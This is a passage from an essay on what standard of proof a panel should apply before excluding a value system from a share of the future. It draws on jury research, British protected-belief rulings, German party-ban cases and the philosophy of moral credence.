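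The size of the gap depends on how researchers measure it. Horowitz and Kirkpatrick asked people to state a threshold, while Hartsough and colleagues inferred one from people's choices and got 82.55%, much closer to the judges' figure. The judges' figure is a stated threshold, like Horowitz and Kirkpatrick's.

Real jurors also misunderstand their instructions. Contarino describes a study of 558 people called for jury duty in Michigan, who received a questionnaire by post after their service. Those who had sat on criminal cases correctly answered fewer than half of the questions on jurors' duties and procedure, and fewer than a third knew that the prosecution had the burden of proof. Asking the judge about these matters did not help.

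Many people in England, however, set the standard impossibly high. English judges tell juries to convict only if they are "sure". *How sure is 'sure' enough?* (New Law Journal, 2026) reports a survey by researchers at City Law School and LSE in which 76% of respondents thought "sure" meant "absolutely certain", while 10% thought "probable" was enough. Just over half said that any doubt at all required an acquittal, and only 5% correctly identified both the level of probability and the kind of doubt. *How sure is 'sure'?* (New Law Journal, 2026) reports that the law professor Michael Zander had earlier found that about half the public wanted 100% certainty.

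An average can hide this disagreement. A group in which half the members require 60% and half require 100% has a mean threshold of 80%, though no member would apply that standard. If a panel had to be unanimous, one member who required 100% could block every exclusion, however strong the evidence.

People may not be good judges of whether they understand the standard. *Beyond a reasonable doubt (2026)*, a study of 220 lay people, found that the concept was vague to them and that its meaning varied from person to person. Their reported understanding and confidence did not differ significantly between "sure" and "firmly convinced". Those who felt they understood a definition better were more confident about applying it and thought wrongful convictions less likely, but that is not evidence that they understood it correctly.

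### Thresholds that move with the case

Mock jurors also change how much proof they require according to whether the punishment seems fair, so a harsh penalty can make them demand more (Kerr, 1978). Kerr tested individuals, and his mathematical models predicted a larger effect in juries. Martin and Schum (1987), reviewed in Lundrigan, Dhami and Mueller-Johnson (2018), found that mock jurors raised their threshold for murder. Simon's judges, by contrast, gave almost the same threshold for murder as for petty theft.

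Conklin (2020), in *Reasonable Doubt Ratcheting*, tested whether sympathy has a similar effect. Each of 98 students read one short case. Some read about a tired student on an overnight shift at a petrol station who had allegedly sold one can of beer to a 20-year-old. Others read about a man who had allegedly assaulted an elderly woman on a dare. The average threshold was 80.2% for the clerk and 61.9% for the assailant. Across both cases, 14.5% of participants set it at 50% or less.

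Conklin thinks participants raised the standard to acquit the person they sympathised with and lowered it to convict the one they disliked. But the crimes differed in seriousness, so sympathy may not explain the whole gap. Participants also chose a verdict before they stated a threshold, so some may have picked a number to justify a decision they had already made. A survey that asks only for thresholds would not detect this.

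Horowitz and Kirkpatrick's trial also suggests that thresholds are not fixed in advance. Given the same instructions, jurors stated lower thresholds when the evidence was weak than when it was strong.

People may not apply a threshold. Gary Wells (1992) asked participants to decide whether the Blue Bus Company was liable for running over a woman's dog. When they learned that the company accounted for 80% of the traffic on the road, they put the probability that its bus was responsible at 80% on average, but only 8.2% found the company liable. When they learned instead that an attendant had recorded a blue bus there at the time, and that such records were wrong 20% of the time, they gave the same average probability, but 67.1% found the company liable. The probability people state therefore does not by itself predict their verdict.

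### Surprise as an alternative to probability

Some of these problems might come from asking people for probabilities. The law professor Michael Risinger has proposed asking jurors how surprised they would be to learn that a claim was false, with answers such as "mildly surprised" or "astonished". Cheng and Ginther (2018) tested a version of this in *Surprise vs. Probability as a Metric for Proof*. They wrote seven short murder cases, ranging from one in which the defendant was almost certainly innocent to one in which the shooting was on video, and analysed the answers of 469 people who had each read one case. Participants gave a verdict and answered one of four questions on a scale from 0 to 100: how probable it was that the defendant did it, how probable that he did not, how surprised they would be to learn that he did, or how surprised to learn that he did not.

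Surprise at innocence accounted for almost as much of the variation in verdicts as the probability of guilt did (squared correlations of 0.52 and 0.63). The two reversed questions accounted for much less, at 0.32 for surprise at guilt and 0.25 for the probability of innocence. For cases of medium strength, a typical participant put the probability of innocence at about 50% but expected only about 20 points of surprise at guilt. Cheng and Ginther could not explain the mismatch.

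Asking people how surprised they would be may also make them less likely to ignore base rates. Another 357 people read about a vandal at a baseball ground where 85% of the fans wore green and 15% wore blue. A witness who identified colours correctly 80% of the time said the vandal wore blue. Out of 100 fans, the witness would correctly call 12 blue and wrongly call 17 blue, so the probability that the vandal wore blue is 12 out of 29, or 41%. When asked for this probability, 80% of people gave an answer above 50%. When asked how surprised they would be to learn that the vandal wore green, only 57% gave an answer above 50.

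It is hard to say how much of an improvement this is, because a score of 50 on a surprise scale does not mean a 50% probability and the surprise answers were widely scattered. Cheng and Ginther call the study exploratory and urge caution. They did not test Risinger's word categories, which might bring back the vagueness of verbal standards.

### What carries over to a panel

A panel that borrowed the criminal standard might apply it less strictly than a court does. Hartsough and colleagues also gave their instructions to people making medical, scientific or financial decisions, and the threshold for "beyond a reasonable doubt" fell from 82.55% to 66.12%. In a separate task, 72 people judged whether dots on a screen were moving together, and the threshold was 71.11%. The legal setting made people stricter even when the researchers equated the costs of a wrong decision. So a panel that saw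 itself as a court might exclude fewer value systems than one that saw itself as a scientific committee, even under the same rule. But no one has run the experiment with value systems, and the stakes would be far higher than in these scenarios.

The people drafting the rule should not require doubts to be "grave" or "substantial" before they count in a value system's favour, because that makes exclusion easier. They should avoid the phrase "moral certainty". O'Connor could say that Sandoval's jurors were deciding facts and not the ethics of his conduct, but a panel would be deciding ethics. Its members might well read the phrase as certainty that their own morality is correct. Simplifying the rule also carries a risk. Contarino reports a review of 75 studies with 12,184 participants in which simpler instructions helped mock jurors apply the law but made their verdicts harsher, whatever the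 instructions contained.

The question also needs to be framed the same way for every panellist. Cheng and Ginther's participants did not treat the probability of innocence as 100% minus the probability of guilt. Panellists might likewise give incompatible answers if some estimated how likely a value system is to be abhorrent and others how likely it is to deserve a share.

The effect of sympathy that Conklin found is harder to guard against. A trial judge can tell jurors to ignore their dislike of the defendant, because they are judging what the defendant did. Panellists can't set aside their reaction to a value system as easily, because part of their job is to decide whether it is abhorrent. If their disgust also lowered the amount of proof they required, it would count twice. By Kerr's finding on punishment, panellists who thought permanent exclusion too harsh would instead require more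 proof.

A stated number would make such shifts easier to notice, and Kagehiro and Stanton's experiments suggest that people respond to one. But their jurors only had to decide whether somebody had proved a claim, under settled moral and legal rules. Nobody has tested whether a 90% standard would have the same effect on people who also had to decide what counts as abhorrent.

Wells's result creates a further difficulty for any panel that relies on history. Suppose 90% of past movements with a certain doctrine persecuted outsiders when they gained power. Panellists might accept a 90% probability that the next such movement would do the same and still refuse to exclude it, because the figure describes other movements. A historian's testimony about the movement itself might persuade them even if it left the probability unchanged. The rule would have to state whether statistics about similar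 groups are enough to exclude a movement.

Dhami and colleagues recommend testing instructions on ordinary people before courts adopt them. The designers of an exclusion procedure could do the same with their own panellists and a few invented value systems, varying the standard while keeping the evidence fixed. They could do this with few resources before any real claim to a share came up.

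## Verbal tests that already exclude beliefs and parties

Courts in Britain and Germany already decide whether a set of views is too objectionable for the law to protect, though no court has ruled on whether a value system should get a share of the long-term future. British employment tribunals decide which beliefs the law protects from discrimination by employers, and Germany's Federal Constitutional Court decides whether to ban a political party. Unlike mock jurors, these judges must explain what makes a view unacceptable, and their tests use only words.

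The penalties for failing these tests are mild compared with permanent exclusion from most of the universe. A worker whose belief fails the British test loses one kind of legal claim, and a banned German party loses its organisation and assets, but the worker and the party's supporters can keep their beliefs.

In every such case, how bad the views must be is a separate question from how sure the judges must be that they are that bad. A test can cover the first in detail and leave out the second.

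### "Worthy of respect in a democratic society"

The British test comes from a dispute over corporal punishment in Scottish schools. Grace Campbell and Jane Cosans objected to the practice, and one school kept a boy out for as long as his parents refused to let him be beaten. The European Convention on Human Rights requires states to respect parents' "philosophical convictions" in education. In *Campbell and Cosans v The United Kingdom*, the European Court of Human Rights (1982) limited these to convictions that are "worthy of respect" in a democratic society and compatible with human dignity. The mothers' objection met this test, so the judges did not have to decide which convictions would fail it.

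British judges later borrowed the phrase for employment law. CMS Law-Now's *Can a belief in climate change be a philosophical belief* (2009) traces it through an earlier appeal, *McClintock v Department of Constitutional Affairs*, to the case that fixed the present test. Tim Nicholson said that the property company Grainger had dismissed him because of his views on climate change. He believed that humanity was heading for catastrophe and had a moral duty to prevent it. In *Grainger Plc and Others v Nicholson* (2009), Mr Justice Burton held that the law could protect such a belief, and listed five conditions:

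1. The person genuinely holds the belief.
2. It is a belief, and not just an opinion based on the information available at present.
3. It concerns a weighty and substantial aspect of human life.
4. It is reasonably cogent, serious, coherent and important.
5. It is worthy of respect in a democratic society, compatible with human dignity and not in conflict with other people's fundamental rights.

Only the fifth condition excludes a belief for being bad. Burton gave some idea of how bad it must be by saying that a racist or homophobic political philosophy would fail, as Thompsons Solicitors' *Grainger plc and ors v Nicholson* explains. But he did not say how sure a tribunal must be that a philosophy is racist before excluding it.

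Unlike the other conditions, the first is a question of fact: whether someone holds the belief. The original tribunal had accepted Nicholson's belief without examining whether he really held it. According to Brightmine's *Grainger plc and others v Nicholson EAT/0219/09*, it should have found only that a belief of this kind could qualify, since nobody had given evidence or faced cross-examination on his sincerity. Tribunals settle such facts by the ordinary civil standard, the balance of probabilities. Whether that standard also makes sense for judging a sincere belief unworthy of respect depends on whether a moral verdict can have a probability.

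For most of the next ten years, the fifth condition had little effect. According to *Beliefs Unworthy of Respect in a Democratic Society*, an article about tribunal decisions, tribunals protected, for example, opposition to fox hunting and a belief in the "higher purpose" of public service broadcasting, but not a belief in wearing a poppy. They protected vegetarianism in one case but not in another. These cases tended to depend on the third and fourth conditions, whether the belief was weighty or cogent enough. The inconsistency over vegetarianism therefore had nothing to do with how offensive anyone found it.

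### Forstater: one belief, two results

The fifth condition decided the case of Maya Forstater, a researcher who lost her work with the Center for Global Development, a think tank, after writing online about sex and gender. *When is a belief not worthy of respect in a democratic society?* (Brown, 2021) describes her belief as the view that biological sex is real, important and immutable, and that people should not conflate it with gender identity. On this view, it is a neutral fact that a trans woman is male.

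Judge Tayler heard the case alone and, as the *Appellant's Skeleton Argument* (2021) records, sent out his judgment in December 2019. According to DLA Piper's *Forstater v CGD Europe (2022)*, he accepted that the belief met the first four conditions but rejected it on the fifth. He found Forstater's view "absolutist", and found that a core part of it was that she would refer to people by the sex she thought appropriate, even if this violated their dignity or created a hostile environment for them. He therefore concluded that the belief was not worthy of respect in a democratic society. Morton Fraser MacRoberts (2021) adds that he gave weight to the "enormous pain" that misgendering can cause.

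Forstater appealed, and the Employment Appeal Tribunal ruled in her favour in June 2021 in *Maya Forstater v CGD Europe and Others*. The tribunal began from the European Convention's articles on freedom of belief and freedom of expression, which set "only a modest threshold" for protection, according to 11KBW's *Employment Appeal Tribunal hands down important judgment on protected beliefs*. If British equality law has to fit those articles, the fifth condition can exclude very little. The tribunal therefore excluded only beliefs akin to Nazism or totalitarianism, or beliefs "espousing violence and hatred in the gravest of forms", as reported in L&E Global's *UK*.

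Forstater's belief was nowhere near that. Many people shared it, and it was not aimed at destroying the rights of trans people. The panel accepted that some would find it offensive or distressing, but held that holding and expressing it did not inherently interfere with anyone's rights.

The panel reversed the decision because Tayler had set the threshold for excluding a belief from protection too low, not because of new evidence about Forstater. It raised the threshold and distinguished a belief from what its holder might do at work, which Tayler had not separated. The law can protect someone's belief and still let an employer act against the harassment of a colleague. The "no slavery, no torture" rules of *AI 2040* make a similar distinction.

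The new wording still does not settle how certain a tribunal must be. Suppose a tribunal had to assess a small movement whose leaflets use coded language, and thought it 60% likely that the code called for violence against a minority. The belief would fail the 2021 test only if the code did call for violence. The panel said what to look for but not whether 60% is enough. It would be enough under the ordinary civil standard, which requires only that something be more likely than not, but the panel did not choose that standard with the exclusion of a belief in mind.

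### Whether the narrower wording made rulings more consistent

Two later appeals suggest that tribunals can apply the 2021 wording without much trouble. In *Mackereth v Department for Work and Pensions* (2022), a Christian doctor objected to using transgender people's chosen pronouns. A tribunal had excluded his beliefs before the Forstater appeal. The appeal tribunal held that this was a mistake, though he lost his case on other grounds. In *Thomas v Surrey and Borders Partnership NHS Foundation Trust* (2024), the claimant was an English nationalist whose views included support for the forced deportation of Muslims. Both the tribunal and the appeal tribunal refused to protect those views.

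Both results are what a reader of the 2021 ruling would predict, but two cases are too few to show that outcomes have become more consistent. Some improvement is also likely because a test that excludes only the equivalent of Nazism clearly doesn't exclude most claimants, so judges will agree about them even if they interpret the wording differently. It would be better to compare how different tribunals judge the same borderline belief, but nobody seems to have run that experiment.

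Many value systems may be borderline cases. "Akin to Nazism" works in employment law because everyone involved knows what the Nazis did, and the beliefs that come before a tribunal are about familiar subjects. A panel dividing the future might have to judge Arbital's "selfish bastards", who would hurt only artificial people. The phrase would not help if one panellist called that the closest thing to Nazism imaginable and another said the resemblance fails because the victims would not otherwise exist.

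### From the Communist Party to the NPD

Article 21(2) of Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, concerns parties that seek to undermine or abolish the "free democratic basic order" or to endanger the country's existence. Only the Federal Constitutional Court can ban one. It has done so twice, banning the Socialist Reich Party, a successor to the Nazis, in 1952 and the Communist Party of Germany (KPD) in 1956.

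The KPD had won 2.2% of the vote in the 1953 federal election and had no realistic path to power. The judges held in 1956 that a party could be unconstitutional even if it had no prospect of success in the foreseeable future, but they required that it actively fight the constitutional order, not just disagree with it.

The court abandoned that position in a case about the National Democratic Party of Germany (NPD), an extreme-right party founded in 1964. The Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the federal states, applied for a ban in 2013. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Headnotes to the Judgment of the Second Senate of 17 January 2017* (2017) set out four things an applicant must establish.

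The party must target human dignity, democracy or the rule of law, the three principles to which the judges confined the free democratic basic order. Its hostility must be clear from its aims or its adherents' behaviour, and its real aims count even if its programme states others. Judges can consider leaders' speeches, training materials and party newspapers, but an ordinary member's remark counts only if it was political and the party approved or condoned it. The party must also act on its aims systematically, because the court bans organisations, not opinions. Finally, there must be "specific and weighty indications" that the party could at least possibly succeed, a requirement the judges called "potentiality".

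The NPD met every condition except the last. It worked methodically to replace the constitution with an authoritarian state for an ethnically defined "people's community", a goal that denied the dignity of everyone outside that community. But it had won 1.3% of the second votes in the 2013 federal election and held no seats in the federal parliament or any state parliament. Its membership had fallen from 28,000 in 1969 to about 5,000 in 2013. The seven judges unanimously refused to ban it and said they disagreed with the 1956 view.

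If the judges of 2017 had applied the 1956 test, they would probably have banned the NPD. It is harder to say whether the KPD would have survived the 2017 test. Its vote was tiny, but a communist government next door backed it, and the 2017 judges would also have considered a party's chance of reaching its aims by means other than elections.

Potentiality concerns the party's chance of success, not the judges' confidence in their findings. A judge can be completely sure that a party has a 3% chance of abolishing democracy and still not know whether 3% is enough. The judges contrasted "possible" with "entirely unlikely", and two people who both estimate 3% could reasonably disagree about which description fits. The judges cited vote shares, seats and membership, but did not say what level of any of them would make a party dangerous enough to ban.

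The judges also refused to trade off the severity of a party's aims against its possibility of success. They held that resemblance to National Socialism is evidence about a party's aims but cannot replace any of the requirements for a ban, and they ruled out a separate proportionality test. A party with monstrous aims therefore needs the same possibility of success as one with merely authoritarian aims. Multiplying the size of a harm by its probability would instead sometimes justify banning a weak party because its aims were so terrible.

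Besides a possible ban, the NPD faced the loss of its public funding. The German Bundestag's paper on the ruling, *Das NPD Urteil des Bundesverfassungsgerichts vom 17 Januar 2017*, points out that the court made bans harder but left lawmakers free to create lesser sanctions by amending the constitution. Lawmakers did so the same year, and parties that are hostile to the constitution but too weak to ban can now lose their public funding. In 2024 the court cut off funding to the NPD, by then renamed Die Heimat, for six years. The party's aims were thus enough to exclude it from public funding but not from politics. The designers of a future division could copy this by giving a reduced or supervised share to a value system that meets only some of the conditions for exclusion.

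The potentiality requirement would work badly for value systems. A party must win power before it can carry out its programme, but a value system that received a galaxy would already have power there. Fanatics who made up one person in ten thousand could never take over Germany, so the 2017 judges would not ban them. If the same fanatics had their own galaxy, nobody could stop them. A panel that copied the German test would find potentiality satisfied almost every time it considered what a group would do within its own share, so its decision would again depend on how bad the group's aims were.

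Requiring action creates the opposite problem. German judges can examine decades of speeches, leaflets and court records, but the holders of a strange new value system may have done nothing yet, perhaps because they never had the chance. If the panel required systematic action, it would admit everyone who had not yet acted. Without that requirement, it would be punishing people for their views alone, which the German judges expressly declined to do.

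### The debate over the AfD

The next test of these rules may be Alternative for Germany (AfD), a party with millions of voters that the authorities have classified as right-wing extremist in parts. By early December 2026 nobody had applied to ban it. The federal government, the Bundestag and the Bundesrat can each apply, as *Debatte um AfD-Verbot*, a running account by the German investigative newsroom Correctiv, explains.

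Pressure to apply for a ban on the AfD grew during the year. In June the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a civil liberties group, concluded in an opinion of about 1,500 pages that the party was unconstitutional. *Bundestagsabgeordnete drängen nach Gutachten auf AfD-Verbotsprüfung* (2026) reported that members of parliament were urging a review. In August, Cem Özdemir, premier of Baden-Württemberg, and Boris Pistorius, the defence minister, proposed proceedings against only the party's ethnic-nationalist wing, focusing on four eastern state branches. In September, after the AfD's success in the Saxony-Anhalt election, Hendrik Wüst, premier of North Rhine-Westphalia, called for a working group of federal and state governments to examine the options.

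Others are wary of a ban. Chancellor Friedrich Merz has called the hurdles "very, very high", and Boris Rhein, premier of Hesse, warned that proceedings could take years and fail as the NPD case did. In a poll of 1,000 people for the newspaper *Bild* in late May, 47% opposed a ban and 38% supported one.

*Högl will AfD-Verbotsantrag über Bundesrat stellen* (2026) reports that Bremen's interior senator, Eva Högl, said in November that she wanted to apply for a ban on the AfD through the Bundesrat. The federal and state interior ministers discussed the party at a meeting in Hamburg. According to the news report *Hamburg*, the meeting's chair, Andy Grote, said on 4 December that they had agreed on no further steps, though he personally thought a review was warranted. *Schnieder will Bund-Länder-Arbeitsgruppe zu AfD-Verbot* (2026) reports a renewed call for a federal-state working group on a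 ban, shortly before the state premiers were due to meet on 10 December.

If a case did reach the court, the AfD probably could not escape a ban for lack of potentiality, as the NPD did, because a party whose politicians might soon run a state interior ministry plainly has a possibility of achieving its aims. The dispute would then be about what those aims are and whose words count as the party's. That is presumably why Özdemir and Pistorius want to concentrate on the branches where they think the evidence is strongest. The constitution does not specify how sure the judges must be about a party's character, but they would have to be surer about the AfD's than they needed to be about the NPD's, because a mistake about the NPD's aims would not have changed the outcome.

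### What the tests leave unstated

None of these courts put a probability in its test, and there is no sign that any of them considered one. The tests differ widely in how bad the views must be, but they require the judges to be about equally sure.

| Test | How bad the views must be | How likely success must be | How sure the judges must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Forstater tribunal, 2019 | Unworthy of respect, which included a readiness to violate other people's dignity | Not part of the test | Not stated |
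| Forstater appeal, 2021 | Akin to Nazism or totalitarianism, or espousing grave violence and hatred | Not part of the test | Not stated |
| KPD, 1956 | Hostile to the constitutional order, with an active fight against it | No prospect needed | Not stated |
| NPD, 2017 | Hostile to human dignity, democracy or the rule of law, with systematic action | At least possible | "Specific and weighty indications" of possible success |

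The German phrase "specific and weighty indications" comes closest to a standard of proof, but it describes the kind of evidence the judges need and applies only to the party's chance of success. The court also has rules to protect the quality of its evidence. An earlier attempt to ban the NPD, begun in 2001, ended without a verdict in 2003 because the state had informants among the party's leaders. Under the 2017 ruling, the authorities must withdraw such informants for the duration of a case, and an application may not rest mainly on material that informants helped to write. A panel on value systems could adopt similar rules whether its standard was verbal or numerical, since a forged manifesto would mislead it equally either way.

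German law does set one relevant number, the six votes needed for a ban, which is two-thirds of the eight-member panel. In 2003, four of the seven judges taking part wanted to continue the case and three did not, and the three prevailed. Such a rule makes exclusion harder without requiring anyone to state a probability. But the judges' private thresholds can still differ, so six judges with low thresholds could ban a party on evidence that six with high thresholds would reject.

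## Whether a probability can attach to a moral verdict

A rule such as "exclude only if at least 90% sure" needs a claim that can be more or less probable. "This value system is too abhorrent to include" contains two such claims, a forecast of what the value system's holders would do with their share and a moral claim that doing this would be bad enough to justify excluding them. People can agree on the forecast but disagree on the moral claim. In the Forstater case, for instance, the two tribunals drew opposite conclusions from the same evidence about her belief.

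Criminal juries regularly answer mixed questions like this. *The Criminal Jury, Moral Judgments, and Political Representation* (Lee, 2018) lists several, including whether the police used excessive force and whether a defendant acted in a heinous or cruel manner. Jurors must decide both what happened and how to evaluate it, but they return a single answer.

### One number for two claims

Suppose a panel is 95% sure that a movement would use its galaxy to breed artificial people as servants, and 95% sure that doing so is bad enough for exclusion. If the two claims are independent, meaning that the truth of one doesn't make the other more or less probable, the panel should multiply the figures and be about 90% sure that the movement deserves exclusion (0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025). If it is 90% sure of each claim, it should be 81% sure of the verdict.

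A 90% rule can therefore require 90% confidence in each claim or 90% confidence in the conclusion. A panel that is 90% sure of each claim must exclude the movement under the first reading but admit it under the second. At the threshold, the first reading accepts a 19% risk of wrongful exclusion and the second a 10% risk. Drafters who borrowed from criminal law could adopt the first reading without noticing. As Lee (2015) explains in *Reasonable Doubt and Moral Elements*, American law requires the prosecution to prove each element of a crime beyond a reasonable doubt, but does not apply that standard to the elements taken together.

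The two claims may not be independent, since a panellist who finds a doctrine disgusting may overestimate both how dangerous its holders are and how bad their plans would be. But the probability that both claims hold can never exceed that of the less likely claim. If a panel is 90% sure of each, the probability that both hold lies between 80%, if errors about the two claims never occur together, and 90%, if they always do.

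Each further claim that a rule requires lowers the probability that all of them are true. A careful rule might also require that no milder measure, such as a ban on certain conduct, would prevent the harm. If a panel is 90% sure of each of three independent claims, the probability that all three are true is about 73%. The panel would need to be about 96.5% sure of each to reach 90% overall.

The result also depends on how the forecast is worded. Suppose the panel thinks there is a 70% chance that the movement would torture the people it created, a 25% chance that it would only enslave them, and a 5% chance that it would leave everyone alone. The panel is 99% sure that torture justifies exclusion and 90% sure that slavery does. If it counts only torture, it gets 0.70 × 0.99, or 69%, and does not exclude the movement. If it also counts slavery, it adds 0.25 × 0.90 and gets 92%, which is enough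 to exclude it.

A third option is to apply the number only to the forecast and have the panel vote on the moral claim. Most American judges who have considered the matter would probably prefer this, because they do not think a standard of proof makes sense for a moral claim.

### The courts' denial

The issue comes up in death penalty cases. The jury first decides whether the defendant is guilty. In a separate phase, it weighs aggravating factors, such as killing for money, against mitigating ones, such as a deprived childhood, and decides between death and a lesser sentence.

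In *Kansas v. Carr* (2016), the US Supreme Court voted eight to one to reverse a ruling by Kansas's highest court that had vacated three men's death sentences. The Kansas court had objected that the trial judges did not tell jurors that mitigating circumstances need no proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Justice Antonin Scalia held that the Constitution does not require such an instruction, and he doubted whether a standard of proof could apply to mitigation. He considered the existence of an aggravating factor a purely factual matter, but he called the existence of mitigation "largely a judgment call (or perhaps a value call)" and thought the final weighing was mostly a question of mercy. He concluded that it "would mean nothing" to give jurors either the criminal or the civil standard for deciding whether someone deserves mercy.

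Scalia accepted that a judge could set a standard of proof for the facts behind a mitigating circumstance and let the jury decide the moral question without a standard. He expected this to confuse jurors. A panel judging value systems would have less reason to be confused, since it would have months to learn the distinction, while jurors hear about it only once.

Two things in the case count against Scalia's view. The Kansas juries had already done what he thought meaningless, or something very close to it. Their instructions required the state to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that mitigating circumstances did not outweigh the aggravating ones, and Scalia found this instruction clear. He also called the aggravating factors purely factual, but one of them was that the Carr brothers had killed in an "especially heinous, atrocious or cruel manner". Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in a footnote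 to her dissent that she could not see how this was any less of a value call than the mitigating circumstances.

The best-known comparison comes from an earlier federal case. Marvin Gabrion's jury found beyond a reasonable doubt that he killed a woman intentionally and that two aggravating factors were present. It then decided, without a stated standard of proof, that the aggravating factors sufficiently outweighed the mitigating ones. Gabrion argued that this decision also required proof beyond a reasonable doubt, because the Supreme Court requires it for any fact that raises the maximum penalty. In 2013 the full Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected his argument, as six other federal appeals courts had already done (*United States v. Gabrion*, CounselStack). The judges held that weighing involves shades of grey, "like saying that Beethoven was a better composer than Brahms",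 and that the result is "not a finding of fact, but a moral judgment".

*Gabrion* is a narrower ruling than the comparison suggests. The judges had to decide whether the Constitution requires the standard for this step, and they could answer no without holding that the standard would be meaningless there. Their line between fact and value is also hard to draw. One of their examples of a factual finding is that a defendant acted with "deliberate cruelty", but a jury can't decide that without a view about what counts as cruel.

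*Reasonable Moral Doubt* (Atiq 2022) describes state courts that have taken the opposite position. New Jersey's highest court held in 1987 that fairness requires jurors to be sure beyond a reasonable doubt that the aggravating factors outweigh the mitigating ones, and Colorado's held much the same in 1990. Connecticut's highest court wrote in 2003 that people quite commonly attach a degree of certainty to a moral judgement. A Utah judge took an unusual middle position in 1980, saying that jurors could apply "beyond a reasonable doubt" to whether someone deserves death, but that "more likely than not" would be meaningless there. On that view, a panel could apply "beyond a reasonable doubt" to moral claims but would struggle to apply a 51% threshold.

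### What a degree of moral belief is

A degree of belief, or credence, is how confident a person is in a claim, on a scale from 0 to 1. Whether anyone can have a credence in a moral claim depends partly on what moral judgements are. Cognitivists hold that they are beliefs, which can be true or false, while non-cognitivists hold that they express feelings, intentions or decisions. On the simplest non-cognitivist view, calling lying wrong is like booing a basketball team, and it would be odd to ask how probable a boo is.

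Atiq, who teaches law and philosophy at Cornell, argues that judges who say that moral questions have no standard of proof are in effect non-cognitivists. A judge who believes that moral truth depends on each person's preferences can still make sense of moral doubt, since people can be unsure of their preferences. Only non-cognitivism readily explains why such doubt would make no sense. But in a 2020 survey, 69% of the 1,641 philosophers who gave an opinion accepted or leaned towards cognitivism, and 21% towards non-cognitivism.

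The main defence of moral degrees of belief is that people plainly seem to have them, and that they differ from strength of feeling. Atiq illustrates a point made by the philosopher Michael Smith with two examples. Someone may be very confident that jumping a queue is wrong but not care much about it. The same person may strongly oppose the death penalty while being much less confident that it is always wrong. Confidence and importance can vary independently, but a theory that reduces moral judgement to desire can represent both only by the strength of the desire. Smith took this as an argument against non-cognitivism.

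Non-cognitivists object that once the facts are settled, nothing is left to be unsure about. Two people can agree on every consequence of a lie and still disagree about whether it was wrong. In most factual disputes, people eventually converge or lose confidence, but moral disputes often persist, which suggests to them that the parties want different things. If a panellist has decided to exclude a movement and knows exactly what it would do, attaching a probability of 90% to her verdict seems to describe only how settled she feels.

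Some non-cognitivists hold that a person's confidence in a moral judgement is how strongly she expects it to survive new information and further reflection. Atiq objects that people who deliberate think about the evidence in front of them, and that few jurors would take a question about reasonable doubt to be about their future opinions. That is a fair objection to the account as a description of ordinary doubt, but a panel could use a different standard. It could ask members how likely they are to reach the same verdict after another year of study, a question that does have an answer between 0 and 1.

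These theories also affect how a panel can use its members' figures. If there is one moral truth, a member at 90% and another at 20% disagree about it, and it makes sense to ask who is nearer the truth. If each member's moral claims are only about her own preferences, the two figures apply to different claims, so their average is not the probability of any claim. Smith's distinction matters whichever theory is right. A member who writes down 95% may be reporting how much she hates a doctrine, so the panel has to ask only for her confidence.

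### Doubt without moral facts

Atiq gives two reasons why courts should not refuse to apply a standard of proof to moral questions on the ground that they have no true answers. One is neutrality. Judges usually avoid deciding a case on a contested theory of constitutional interpretation when narrower grounds will do, and he thinks they should treat theories about the nature of morality the same way. The public is divided about these theories. In a 2008 study by Goodwin and Darley, people tended to treat ethical claims as almost as objective as scientific ones, but about 30% of their answers about moral disagreements pointed the other way. In a later study of 172 people, 77% gave non-cognitivist answers to abstract questions. A panel dividing the future would have even more reason to be neutral, because the groups whose shares it decided would disagree about the nature of morality too.

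His other reason is an argument meant to work even if moral claims are not factual. It starts from an idea in the theory of knowledge, that how much evidence a person needs before believing something depends on what is at stake. On an ordinary day you might believe a reliable friend who tells you it will rain tomorrow. If you have planned a large outdoor event, you would also check the forecast. The facts and the friend's reliability have not changed, but it is reasonable to doubt her now because a mistake would matter more.

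Asking what to do with a defendant makes the consequences of a factual mistake vivid. Someone who says "I'm not sure he deserves death" may therefore be expressing doubt about ordinary facts, such as whether he planned the killing, a doubt that becomes reasonable only when his life depends on the answer. Asking jurors whether they are sure beyond a reasonable doubt that he deserves to die prompts them to re-examine those facts. All of this can be true even if the word "deserves" does not describe a fact.

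Atiq thinks the order of a capital trial makes the question necessary. Jurors settle many of the facts in the first phase, when only conviction is at stake. In the second phase, the defence sometimes offers nothing. This happened in about a quarter of the death sentences that Tennessee's highest court had upheld under its current statute by the early 1990s. If the judge then tells jurors only to weigh the factors, they may feel bound by findings they made when less depended on them. Prosecutors will probably remind them that they have already found those facts beyond a reasonable doubt.

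He calls this a prediction that experiments could test, and the evidence is mixed. Economists who studied old English trials, in which jurors had a good idea of the likely sentence, found that juries convicted more often once the death penalty was abolished for an offence. But in a 2017 online experiment, mock jurors were no less willing to convict when they expected a harsher punishment. Atiq gives more weight to the historical trials, because imaginary stakes may not change how people form beliefs.

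A panel deciding whether to permanently exclude a value system should re-examine any finding that was made for another purpose. Suppose an earlier committee found that a movement mistreats its members, and used this only to justify inspections. Evidence that was good enough for inspections may not be good enough for an irreversible decision. The final question should be whether the panelists are sure that the movement deserves exclusion, because if asked only about mistreatment, they would be tempted to copy the old answer.

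The argument helps less with the hardest cases. Suppose the panel knows for certain that a group would own and hurt artificial people, as in Arbital's "selfish bastards" example, and is unsure only whether this is bad enough to justify exclusion. Atiq treats doubt about a decision as doubt about the facts behind it, heightened by the stakes. Here the facts are certain, so on his account there is no doubt for a standard to apply to. A panel that wants its standard to cover this case has to accept that people can be unsure of a moral claim itself.

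It also supports words more than numbers. Atiq thinks it's a stretch to assign probabilities even to ordinary legal facts, such as whether the defendant was at the scene. He suggests that "reasonable doubt" may cover a range, perhaps 85% to 98%, with the exact point depending on context. A fixed 90% can't vary by case, but exclusion cases all have similar stakes, so a drafter could account for them when choosing the figure.

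### When reasonable people disagree

Youngjae Lee, a law professor, accepts that jurors could apply the criminal standard to moral questions but argues that they should not. Lee distinguishes the factual elements of a crime, which concern what happened, from moral elements such as "reckless", "unjustifiable" and "cruel". If reasonable people disagree about whether some conduct was cruel, a doubt about its cruelty is reasonable. Under that standard, jurors must then acquit even when they all know what the defendant did and think it cruel. Crimes defined in moral terms would cover only cases that no reasonable person disputes. Lee adds that this would make such laws a weaker guide to responsible behaviour, and that it makes little sense to ask jurors to make a moral decision and then forbid them to act on most of their moral beliefs.

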